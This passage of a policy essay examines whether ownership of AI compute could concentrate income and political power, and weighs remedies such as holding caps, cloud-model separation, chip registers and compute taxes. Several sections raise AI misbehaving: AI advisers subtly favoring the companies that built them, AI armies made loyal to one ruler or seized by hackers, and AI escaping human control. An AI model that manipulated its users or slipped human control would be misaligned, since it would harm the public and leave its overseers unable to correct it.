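The brain comparison is weak evidence. Its range covers a factor of 100 because nobody knows which events in a brain should count as operations. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed, but they can run all night. Most importantly, the number of operations doesn't measure whether the software can do a job, since a chip can run a useless model as fast as a good one.

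An estimate based on what models actually do gives a much larger number. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers on each. If the whole stock of 31 million ran equally efficient models, it would supply about 450 million workers, more than 70 times the highest brain estimate. The 90 percent interval, scaled the same way, runs from 26 million to 19 billion. Developers also need compute for research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Setting aside half of the stock for those uses would leave enough for about 225 million workers.

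Judging by prices, even this figure is probably too high if "worker" means someone who can do a whole job. At $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, 15 digital workers cost $31 to $38 a day, or a little over $2 each. If they could replace employees, companies would bid the price of the chips up to many times that level. AI evidently can't yet do enough of the tasks in most jobs to replace the people who do them.

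Renting the entire stock for a year at these prices would cost $350 to $430 billion. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, and workers earn roughly half of it. The rent on all the world's AI compute would therefore be less than 1 percent of what people earn by working, before subtracting the cost of the chips and their electricity. Rents have risen since August 2025, but even at twice these prices, the total would be less than 1 percent of world output. For most of the world's income to go to compute, as predicted in step 6 of the argument, compute's share would have to grow more than fiftyfold.

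## Would wealth from compute become political power?

Compute earns too little today for anyone to observe what its owners would do with most of the world's income, so the evidence for step 7 of the argument has to be indirect. Writers on the subject describe how people would lose the influence they have now, and they point to oil states, whose governments already get their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work.

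### How people would lose influence

The most direct loss for workers is the leverage they get from striking. If workers walk out of a factory that makes $1 million a day, the owner loses that money every day until they come back, but loses almost nothing if AI can take over the next morning. In a Time op-ed, Drago and Laine call work most people's "primary bargaining chip" and argue that workers could bargain for higher wages and a 40-hour week because the economy depended on them.

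Workers' leverage wouldn't shrink in step with labor's share of income. As long as one essential task still needs people, the few who do it can strike and halt everything that depends on it, much as dockworkers can today. Their leverage may even grow as other tasks are automated, until AI can do theirs too.

OpenAI's staff still have some of this leverage because the company can't yet do without them. Greg Brockman, its president, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to a political group that opposes strict AI regulation after many employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

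Compute owners, meanwhile, would be able to withhold AI services, much as workers withhold labor in a strike. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) includes, as part of an unlikely worst case, AI companies putting pressure on whole countries by denying them access to applications they depend on. OpenAI used this tactic on a small scale when it decided to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

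The second loss is that of the state's financial incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse." Suppose a year of school costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime wages by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state gets $15,000 back, so it makes a profit. If AI does all the work, the state gets nothing back. It will then pay for the school only if voters insist or somebody in charge thinks that education is good in itself.

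The state would have to get most of its money from the owners of compute. Hadshar fears that governments would then mainly serve the AI companies that paid for them, even if elections continued. Carvalho expects the economic elite to have good reason to undo public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He points out that rich countries built their welfare states to ward off socialist revolutions, which an elite that doesn't need workers would fear less.

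Third, leaders would no longer need the consent of the people who carry out their orders. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Hadshar argues that somebody has to convince all these people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce that obeys its operator would make this unnecessary.

The same applies to soldiers. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. If an army used AI systems, a head of state could have them trained to be loyal to him personally instead of to the law, or someone with much better hackers could take control of them. She grants that democracies rarely turn into dictatorships and that mature ones almost never have coups, but that record comes entirely from countries with human armies.

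Wealth matters less for this third mechanism than for the others, since a general could seize power with rented chips.

Finally, owners could buy persuasion. A human lobbyist can work on only a handful of legislators at a time, but someone with a million AI workers could assign about 1,900 to each of the 535 members of the US Congress. Hadshar imagines campaigns tailored to each member that combine donations with AI help in getting reelected. She also worries about AI advisers that subtly favor the companies that built them, because people will rely on such advice more when events move too fast to follow. But she admits nobody knows how well any of this would work. People may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion, and a thousand AI lobbyists may be no more persuasive than one.

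Rich people already try to turn money into power. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets. Graham still thinks this is true of most, but says he has since seen others tilt elections, pay for pardons and buy news media.

These mechanisms can work without anyone planning a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Each replacement of people with AI weakens that incentive a little, and a loss of influence in one area makes the next loss easier. For example, a company without workers can lobby a government that no longer depends on wage taxes. The paper is concerned with humanity as a whole, so on its account even the owners of compute could eventually lose their influence.

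### What oil did to democracy

Drago and Laine state as fact in their Time op-ed that oil-rich governments can stay in power without investing in their people, but political scientists have argued about this for 25 years.

Michael Ross started the modern debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country relied on oil exports, the more authoritarian it tended to be, even when he allowed for differences in income and looked beyond the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations:

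- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say.
- They can afford stronger security forces.
- Oil wealth doesn't move people into the industrial and service jobs that have usually gone along with demands for democracy.

Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states in the developing world had become 50 percent more likely to have autocratic rulers than countries without oil.

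Comparing countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia has both oil and an absolute monarchy, but its kings were in power before anyone found the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo therefore followed 168 countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They tested whether a country became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose, and whether it fell behind neighbors that had little such income. They found no sign of either, and in many of their tests more resource income went along with more democracy.

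Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) by splitting the same data into periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. After governments nationalized the oil fields, autocracies with a lot of oil were less likely than others to become democracies. This makes sense, because profits that a foreign company takes home can't keep a local ruler in power. But the later period is short, and many other things changed in the 1970s, so the dispute isn't over.

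If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who collects the rent. Companies own most AI compute today, so the AI industry is more like the oil industry before nationalization than like modern Saudi Arabia's. A state that took large stakes in compute could move closer to the harmful case, in which the state collects the rent.

Compute also differs from oil in ways that make the comparison too optimistic. Oil brings in only money, which a ruler has to spend on people who might turn against him. Libya had been exporting oil for eight years when a group of army officers overthrew the king in 1969. Compute could supply the soldiers as well as the money. An economy run by AI also might not need working people as customers, as oil states do.

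However, most oil autocracies weren't democracies when the money arrived, and Norway, which was, still is one. A finding that oil stops autocracies from becoming democratic doesn't show that it makes democracies collapse, which is the more relevant question for the United States, an old democracy whose companies own much of the world's compute. All of these studies also describe countries where most people's work was still worth something, so even a definite answer about oil wouldn't test the most important part of step 7.

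### Why owners would still depend on the state

Owners of compute need somebody to enforce their ownership. If a general or a company's own managers seize a data center, the shareholders need courts and police to get it back. Data centers are also hard to hide or move, and a government can cut the power to any of them. It may not have to, since an order from the US Commerce Department was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

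This dependence protects the public only if the state answers to the public. A dictator can cut the power line to a data center as easily as an elected government can. And a government that relied on one company for most of its revenue and for the AI that ran its army might not dare to cut that company off.

Another reply is that rich democracies already support many people who don't work. About half of all Americans have no paid job, counting children and pensioners. Governments pay for an 80-year-old's hip operation even though she won't earn enough afterwards to repay it in taxes. They evidently have reasons besides profit to look after people, and Oman's spending on public services suggests that even an autocracy can have such reasons.

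But the people who pay for all this are workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners can also vote, and today's officials obey the results of elections. The comparison shows that a group can do well without producing anything, but no democracy has existed in which nobody's work mattered, so we don't know how everybody would fare in one.

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution would get easier as long as democracy lasted. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work and start businesses. With full automation, this reason would mostly disappear. Voters also tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. The blogger thezvi agrees that a democracy would redistribute on a massive scale, and adds that a very small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards. But he doubts that voters would stay in charge once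 they were no longer a source of economic or military power. If they lost control, he writes, any help for people without capital would be charity.

### Would today's property rules survive?

Several writers think the argument assumes too readily that today's property rights will last. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. If AI did bring material abundance, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone already had every material thing they wanted.

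The fairly simple answer to Thompson's question is that the owners could decide whether everyone kept those things. His doubts about property law are harder to dismiss. Thezvi shares them and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI escaping human control. Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

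Some of this skepticism is about alignment. AI that ignores its operators would presumably ignore their property too, so the argument would fail at step 1, before reaching step 7. But property rules could also change while AI remained obedient, and then it would matter who changed them.

A parliament might vote to take half of all compute into public ownership. The owners would lose half their income and much of their influence, so steps 6 and 7 would both be weaker.

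Alternatively, courts might lose the power to enforce shareholders' rights. Suppose a pension fund owns 5 percent of a company whose managers direct an enormous AI workforce, and one year the managers stop paying dividends. If no court can make them pay, the fund gets nothing, while the managers still control the chips. Power would then be at least as concentrated as before, but it would belong to the people who control compute, whether or not they own it. Passive owners, such as savers with index funds, would lose out, so giving everybody a few shares would offer little protection.

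Iranian oil went through both kinds of change. In 1951, Iran's government nationalized a British company's oil fields, which left the company's legal title worth very little. Two years later, Britain and the United States backed a coup against the prime minister responsible. The company returned to Iran because powerful states intervened, but it had to share the oil with others.

Doubts about property law are therefore a much stronger reason to question whether compute owners will be rich than to question whether compute will concentrate power. They also make it more important to know who can start, stop and direct the AI.

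Inequality may also affect whether property rights survive. One of thezvi's readers argues in the comments that these rights have never lasted long once large parts of the population felt they had no stake in the existing order. This is somewhat persuasive, but in the past such people could riot, strike or join an army that might change sides. People disagree about whether they could still threaten anyone after full automation.

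### Power from the ability to disrupt

According to a well-known theory that Trammell and Patel attribute to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize, and they used it to win the vote. If the theory is right, democracy might not last once AI takes that economic power away.

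Trammell and Patel answer that people can also have power because they are "sufficient for destruction". AI might spread this power more widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. An angry former worker could threaten to release one unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. That would be illegal now, but they say whether it stays illegal is a political question. They also draw a comparison to exercise. Work used to keep people fit, and when it no longer did, people could go to the gym instead of returning to the fields. Society could likewise deliberately replace the power that people used to get from their jobs.

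Jan Kulveit, as relayed by thezvi, objects that people's useful capacity for violence would go to zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working and they would lose control of the state too. Hadshar similarly expects strikes and uprisings to have no effect if AI does all the economic and military work. They are probably right about riots and armed revolts, since an army of robots could deal with both. But a single attacker with a virus might succeed even against a far richer defender.

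But a virus is a terrible substitute for a strike. One person can release it, without the broad agreement a strike needs. It kills people who had nothing to do with the dispute, whereas a strike mainly hurts the employer, and nobody can call it off when the demands are met, as strikers can. The threat also isn't very believable, because the blackmailer could easily be among the dead.

The owners would also find it hard to know when to stop paying. If a million people each demanded $100,000 a year, the total would be $100 billion, which the owners in this scenario could afford. But paying them would encourage another million people to demand the same, and at some point the owners would rather put everyone under surveillance than keep paying.

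Trammell and Patel want ordinary people to have enough power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to blackmail the world with the threat of catastrophe. They say this should be possible "with some imagination" but don't describe a mechanism, although others have suggested devices that would let citizens switch off capital. Their argument shows that people wouldn't automatically lose all their power along with their jobs, but they don't yet offer a replacement source of power that anyone could safely rely on.

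### The American midterms of 2026

The US elections of November 3, 2026 give some evidence about the last mechanism, buying influence. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Brockman, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million.

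NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races still open, and that 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. These figures don't show that Leading the Future's money worked better, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

Its clearest success came in a New York primary in June, when Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI regulation law, lost after the two networks spent more than $20 million on his race. But the victory also mobilized supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees were protesting about it when Brockman withdrew his second donation.

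*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI super PACs then changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's figures as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Individual donors gave much more. SpaceX's Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election. About $224 million of it went to supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Democrats were winning all over the country, with a net gain of 262 seats in state legislatures alone, so the Texas results don't show that the money backfired. But they do show that hundreds of millions of dollars couldn't reverse a national swing.

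Political spending also failed to guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Donors may get more for their money by blocking laws than by winning elections. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto, so a determined opponent has several chances to stop it.

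Voters were most hostile to AI companies when they could vote on data centers directly. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that they favored limits in 52 of 53 local measures by mid-November, and credits the count to Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Ballotpedia's own count is lower. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 46 of 47 measures that year up to November 13. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 measures on November 3, which leaves six decided earlier. Akin's total is also six higher than Ballotpedia's, so Akin may have counted those six twice.

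The lower figures are still overwhelming, but many of the 40 wins for limits weren't bans. Voters rejected 13 measures that favored data centers and approved 27 that limited or opposed them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 40 results weren't binding.

A month later, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also broke the pattern by approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). They voted on two financing measures, which brought the year's count to 46 out of 49.

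Winning a vote didn't always stop construction, either. More than 200 data center projects are planned or under way in Ohio, and those that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In one Ohio township, voters passed zoning rules after months of campaigning against an Amazon data center. The township's trustees then took no action on a one-year pause, and Amazon's lawyers gave notice that the company would seek approval to keep building under the new rules, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*.

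The limits may even benefit some owners of compute. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that existing data centers will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Voters may therefore have created a scarcity rent (step 4) for the companies that had already built.

Ohio's voters mostly talked about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials, and few seem to have been voting on who should own the world's AI labor. In a national exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, which suggests a broader unease. But a town's ban on large buildings doesn't change who owns the chips elsewhere.

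The midterms refute the idea that people with AI money can already buy whatever they want in a democracy. They also support Hadshar's expectation that powerful people will resist each other, because AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the fight over regulation. But they are weak evidence about step 7, which concerns a world where labor has lost its value. The people who voted in November could still strike, and their taxes still paid for the government. The officials who counted the ballots and the police who would enforce a ban were also people who could refuse an order to ignore the result.

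The sums were also tiny compared with those the argument implies. Together, the two networks spent about 0.03 percent of what it would cost to rent all the world's AI compute for a year at 2025 prices. If that total rent grew fiftyfold, the same fraction would be nearly $6 billion, and the donors could also use their own AI in the campaign.

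## Could a limit on holdings keep compute dispersed?

The simplest remedy for concentrated ownership would be a law against owning too much. Politicians and researchers have proposed many limits on compute, but most of them restrict something else. There are four main types:

- *A limit on construction* stops or slows the building of data centers, whoever owns them.
- *A holding cap* sets the most compute, or the largest share of it, that one owner may hold.
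- *A limit on training runs* sets the most computation that anyone may use to train a single model.
- *Structural separation* bars a company from owning two layers of the industry at once, such as data centers and AI models.

Only holding caps and structural separation aim to spread compute, or the power that comes with it, among more companies. A limit on training runs could even physically concentrate chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, considers a ban on training above a threshold. To enforce it, governments would move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centers. People could still run existing models, so the plan would not stop one company from owning most of the AI labor.

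### What a construction freeze does to owners

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on March 25, 2026 to halt data center construction nationwide, as PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Data Centers* reports. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the freeze would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation covering issues such as electricity costs and job losses. The bill doesn't address who owns compute, and it would be a poor remedy for concentration because companies that already have chips would keep them while newcomers couldn't build data centers.

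A freeze could also make existing data centers more valuable, even if it lowers the value of the companies that own them. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, argues that a moratorium would immediately reduce the value of AI companies, at least for a while. Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion, with $40 billion for its existing data centers and $60 billion for those they expect it to build. After a freeze, compute gets scarcer and the existing centers double in value to $80 billion, but the expected ones are worth nothing. The shareholders have lost $20 billion, but the company keeps its share of the country's compute and no longer has to worry about new competitors.

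### Nobody has worked out a cap on shares

No published proposal to cap one owner's share of compute seems to specify a threshold, a unit of measurement and a method of enforcement, and the closest ideas have other purposes.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives 5,000 trillion operations a second, or about five H100s, as an example of a cap on the compute one actor could own and use. The cap is meant to slow the development of dangerous AI, though the paper concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress in algorithms very much. This cap would be far too strict as a way to spread ownership. At five per owner, the 31 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026 would require more than six million owners, and no company could own even one ordinary data center.

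*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting the computation companies use and letting them trade their allowances. The goal is efficiency, and a rich company could presumably buy other companies' allowances. The "balance of power guarantees" in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) are closer in purpose to a limit on holdings. They would use mechanisms built into chips to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others. But these guarantees apply to states, and a state could comply even if a single company owned all its chips.

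A cap of 10 percent per owner would limit the five hyperscalers, which together hold 71 percent of the world's compute, to at most 50 percent. They might not have to sell anything to comply. If Google, with about a quarter of the total, stopped buying chips while the world's stock kept doubling every year, its share would fall below 10 percent in about 16 months. A cap is therefore much easier to introduce while the stock is growing fast than after growth slows, when it would require forced sales.

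### Separating clouds from models

Most of the detailed proposals concern structural separation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, compares cloud companies to railroads. A railroad that owned a coal mine could give its own coal the best service, so the Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railroads from carrying goods in which they had a stake. A cloud company with its own AI model has the same incentive to favor its own product when chips are scarce. The article proposes separating the cloud from everything built on top of it, because a regulator can easily see which businesses a company is in but would find it much harder to prove that the company has treated a competitor unfairly.

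The AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* also recommends separation, along with closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships and "bright-line rules" that apply before harm occurs. AI Now intends these rules to stop hyperscalers from favoring their own products and discriminating between customers, rather than to cap their shares, though a cap would be an obvious bright-line rule.

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a blueprint for federal legislation, proposes a more precise rule. A company that rents out computing infrastructure couldn't also own AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on that infrastructure. The rule would apply to cloud companies of any size but exempt companies that don't rent out their computers. The blueprint acknowledges that a developer such as Meta could therefore keep both its data centers and its models. Google would have to split up. SpaceX,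 which rents chips to Anthropic and develops Grok, might avoid a split by ending its leases, which would leave Anthropic with less compute than it had before the law.

Separation would do little to reduce any owner's share of the chips. If Google had to sell its cloud business, the new company would still own an enormous fleet of chips and collect rent on it, but it couldn't direct AI workers of its own. Separation therefore affects step 7 of the argument, about power, more than step 6, about income. It would move power to the developers, who may be even fewer than the owners.

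A separated cloud company could still choose its customers or charge some far more than others. The Yale article therefore recommends combining separation with a duty to serve everyone on equal terms at published prices. This duty would probably help a small developer more than a cap on its cloud provider's holdings would.

The antimonopoly program can also favor fewer owners. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania discuss licenses that would limit entry to parts of the industry. American railroads once built so many competing lines that price wars drove them into bankruptcy or mergers, and Sitaraman and Narechania think high fixed costs could lead to similar waste among AI developers.

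### Why merger control isn't enough

Competition authorities can already block mergers and sue companies that abuse their dominance. They could also challenge the stakes AI companies hold in each other. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that authorities should unwind these stakes because one failure could otherwise bring down several firms. But lawsuits take years, and the Yale article points out that American courts have narrowed antitrust law over the past four decades. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that waiting too long would entrench today's leading companies.

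The bigger problem for compute is that merger control applies when one company buys another, and the hyperscalers got most of their chips by ordering them. A company could go from 10 to 50 percent of the world's compute without a merger to block.

### Two American caps

The United States has tried both a cap on holdings and a cap on mergers. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, introduced a holding cap for mobile phone operators. In any one area, an operator could hold at most 45 megahertz, a quarter of the roughly 180 that the rule covered, so there was room for at least four operators. The FCC raised the limit to 55 megahertz in rural areas in 1999 and abolished the cap at the start of 2003.

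Six companies offered nationwide mobile service at that point. By 2020, mergers had left three. This suggests the cap had helped keep the operators from merging, though it isn't proof. The authorities still reviewed every merger after 2003, and the cost of building national networks gave smaller operators a strong reason to combine with or without a cap.

The banking rule, also from 1994, is weaker. A bank generally can't buy a bank in another state if the two together would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. It can go past 10 percent by attracting more customers, and there is an exception for rescuing failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase to buy the failed First Republic Bank in 2023 when it was already over the limit. The rule has stopped the largest banks from buying healthy rivals, but both JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have grown beyond 10 percent. A compute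 rule modeled on it would let companies pass the limit by building, and that would matter more than it does in banking because building is the normal way to get compute.

The mobile cap is the better model, but the FCC had an easier job than a compute regulator would. It issued every license itself, so it knew who held what. The frequencies also didn't wear out, and nobody could make more of them.

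### What counts toward the limit?

A regulator would first have to choose a unit for measuring compute. Nvidia's newest chips count for more on Li's index than in H100-equivalents, so a company could exceed the limit on one measure but not the other. Outside estimates such as Epoch AI's aren't precise enough for enforcement, so owners would have to report their holdings and inspectors would have to check them.

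The regulator would also have to decide when two companies count as one. The FCC generally added up the holdings of companies linked by a stake of 20 percent or more, and bank law treats 25 percent of the votes as control. AI Now notes that federal utility regulators presume control changes hands when an investor gets more than 10 percent of the votes. Under a 25 percent rule, one investor could own 24 percent of each of four companies that each hold a tenth of all compute, and the regulator would still treat the four as independent. A test based on votes would also miss the large non-voting stakes that cloud companies can hold in AI developers.

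Ownership can be hard to trace, too. AI Now complains that technology companies use special-purpose vehicles, which are separate legal entities, to pay for data centers and keep the debt off their balance sheets. If an outside investor owns most of such an entity but a technology company uses all its chips, a regulator can learn very little from ownership records about who controls the chips.

### How leasing defeats a cap on title

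Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, the law caps each company's ownership at 10 percent, and ten companies own 10 units each. Company A then rents all the units belonging to B, C and D. Each unit rents for $5 and earns $8 from customers.

| Company | Owns | Directs | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | $170 |
| B, C and D, each | 10 | 0 | $50 |
| The other six, each | 10 | 10 | $80 |

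Nobody has broken the law, but A commands 40 percent of the AI labor. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The total is 1,000 for ownership and 2,200 for use. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The cap still has some effect, because A pays rent to three other companies and so receives only 21 percent of the income. A cap on ownership is therefore better at spreading income than at spreading control of compute.

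A similar loophole has already opened in US export controls. The rules stopped Chinese AI developers from buying certain chips, but they could still rent computing power on the same chips in data centers outside China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to deal with this on November 16, 2026. Years of limiting sales had evidently shown that limits on use were also necessary.

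Lawmakers could close the loophole by counting chips toward the limits of both whoever owns them and whoever decides which models run on them. Similarly, when one company managed another's network and could influence its prices or services, the FCC counted the network's frequencies toward the manager's limit too. In the example, A would have to give up all 30 rented units.

A cap on control would affect different companies than a cap on ownership. OpenAI owns hardly any chips, but it used between 11 and 15 percent of the world's working stock at the end of 2025, so it would already have exceeded a 10 percent cap on control.

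Even this cap has loopholes. A could give up its leases and license its model to B, C and D, which would run it on their own chips and pay A a fee. Each company would control 10 units, but A would still have trained the AI that runs on all 40 and set the limits on its use. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether the limit applied at every moment or on average, since a tenant could use 20 percent for half the year and nothing for the other half.

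### A register of chips and leases

To enforce a cap on control, a government would need to know who owns each large group of chips, where the chips are, who rents them and who controls the renter. Chipmakers could record each sale, owners each transfer, and cloud companies each large lease. Most of this information already exists, because cloud companies track their customers' usage in order to bill them.

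*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the argument of Sastry and colleagues (2024) that compute is unusually easy to govern because regulators can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because only a few companies can make it. But the paper adds that anything easy to measure and deny to others is also easy for a company or a government to keep for itself.

A register would have its own risks. It would show spies and competitors who was expanding and how fast. Records of what customers compute could expose trade secrets or private lives. If the government could also switch the chips off, it could threaten to shut off its opponents' chips, and hackers could try to take over the shutoff system. The regulated companies might also capture the regulator.

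A cap on holdings needs less information than most other controls, because a regulator would have to know how much compute each company directs but not what the chips are computing. With a world stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, a regulator enforcing a 10 percent cap could leave owners with fewer than 31,000, or 0.1 percent of the total, off the register. A company would need around a hundred front companies below that size to hide another 10 percent.

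So far, governments and chipmakers have built only pieces of such a system, mostly to catch smugglers. President Biden ordered companies in 2023 to report their large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can verify which chips a data center has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will now require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Those chips are less than 1 percent of the world's stock.

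The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced chips, such as inspections or a signal from the chip itself. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

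The Chip Security Act covers the wrong chips for a cap on holdings. The version quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, applies to chips exported to other countries or transferred within them, so it leaves out the chips in hyperscalers' US data centers. Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticizes the inspections for being "periodic" rather than random, since an owner who knows the date can move the chips. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't tell inspectors who is renting it.

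Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. Companies would need a license to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its license before going online. That could enforce a holding cap very effectively, because the government could refuse licenses above the limit. A future government could also abuse this control over which chips can run.

### Would a cap make things worse?

Computation costs less in large fleets, and a cap could sacrifice some of that saving. Google pays less for computation partly because it is big enough to design its own chips. At today's scale, though, a 10 percent cap would still allow an owner about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what OpenAI, the largest user among the leading developers, had at the end of 2025.

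Higher prices are a more serious danger. The hyperscalers can borrow cheaply and have experience building data centers. If a cap stopped them from expanding and other companies couldn't make up the difference, compute would get scarcer, and every owner would collect a larger scarcity rent. Chilson (2025) testified to Congress that AI tools can help small companies compete with large ones, so anything that reduces the supply of those tools weakens competition in other industries. *Antitrust and AI Key Takeaways From My Congressional Testimony* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that the United States now has to compete with China in AI, unlike during its antitrust case against Microsoft.

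The Yale article replies that companies innovate more when they don't depend on a competitor for their infrastructure. Shareholders might not lose much from a breakup either. *How to Regulate the Cloud* notes that some business and finance experts expect Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to gain financially if they split off their cloud businesses voluntarily. The separated cloud businesses might win customers who hesitate to rent computers from a competitor.

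Another objection is that a cap would replace several powerful owners with one powerful regulator. The regulator's power would depend on how the law was written. It would have little discretion if the statute set a fixed limit and allowed appeals to the courts, but a great deal if the government could withdraw licenses at will. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* instead accepts a central authority. An international body would control the most advanced compute and models, and states would keep the means to shut the system down if the body abused its position, so the plan would rely even more on the off-switches.

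Dispersion could also make AI more dangerous by adding competitors to the race. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay against concentrating AI in one project, concedes that many developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. But the case for centralization is also uncertain, according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might make China speed up. It could have better security, but it would be a more tempting target and would concentrate power further.

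These worries apply less to a 10 percent cap than to a world where everyone can build advanced AI. Ten owners would still be very large companies that a government could inspect. The number of developers might hardly change, since developers can rent chips. Misuse by ordinary people depends much more on who can use the best models than on whether five companies or ten own the chips.

The case for dispersion is that rivals can stop each other. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* argues that the danger of all AIs working toward one goal is smaller if many people can direct them, even when a few companies own the infrastructure. Simple arithmetic suggests that a cap would help, but not enormously. At the end of 2025, the four largest owners could certainly have pooled more than half of the world's compute. If ten owners each held 10 percent, six would have to pool their shares to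 exceed half.

Six companies are harder to bring into a conspiracy than four, and any of them could warn the public. But they would be poor checks on each other if they owned each other's shares, all ran the same model, or had very unequal amounts of AI labor. Under a cap on title, company A could still direct four times as much AI labor as any rival, so the check depends on a cap on control. That is also the version that requires a register of leases and gives the regulator the most power.

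## What would a tax on compute achieve?

A compute tax charges a company a share of what its compute costs or earns but, unlike a holding cap, does not limit how much compute the company may have. *The Wall Street Journal* now treats this once-fringe idea as mainstream, according to Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*. Some supporters want to raise money for displaced workers or public services, and others want to slow automation. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing about which tax to choose before deciding what it is for.

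A tax on compute could be meant to protect jobs or to raise money, but these aims conflict. A tax high enough to stop companies from replacing workers with AI would raise very little, because there would be little AI work to tax, while raising a lot of money requires the AI industry to keep growing. Either tax could leave the same few companies owning the chips.

### How much money would it raise?

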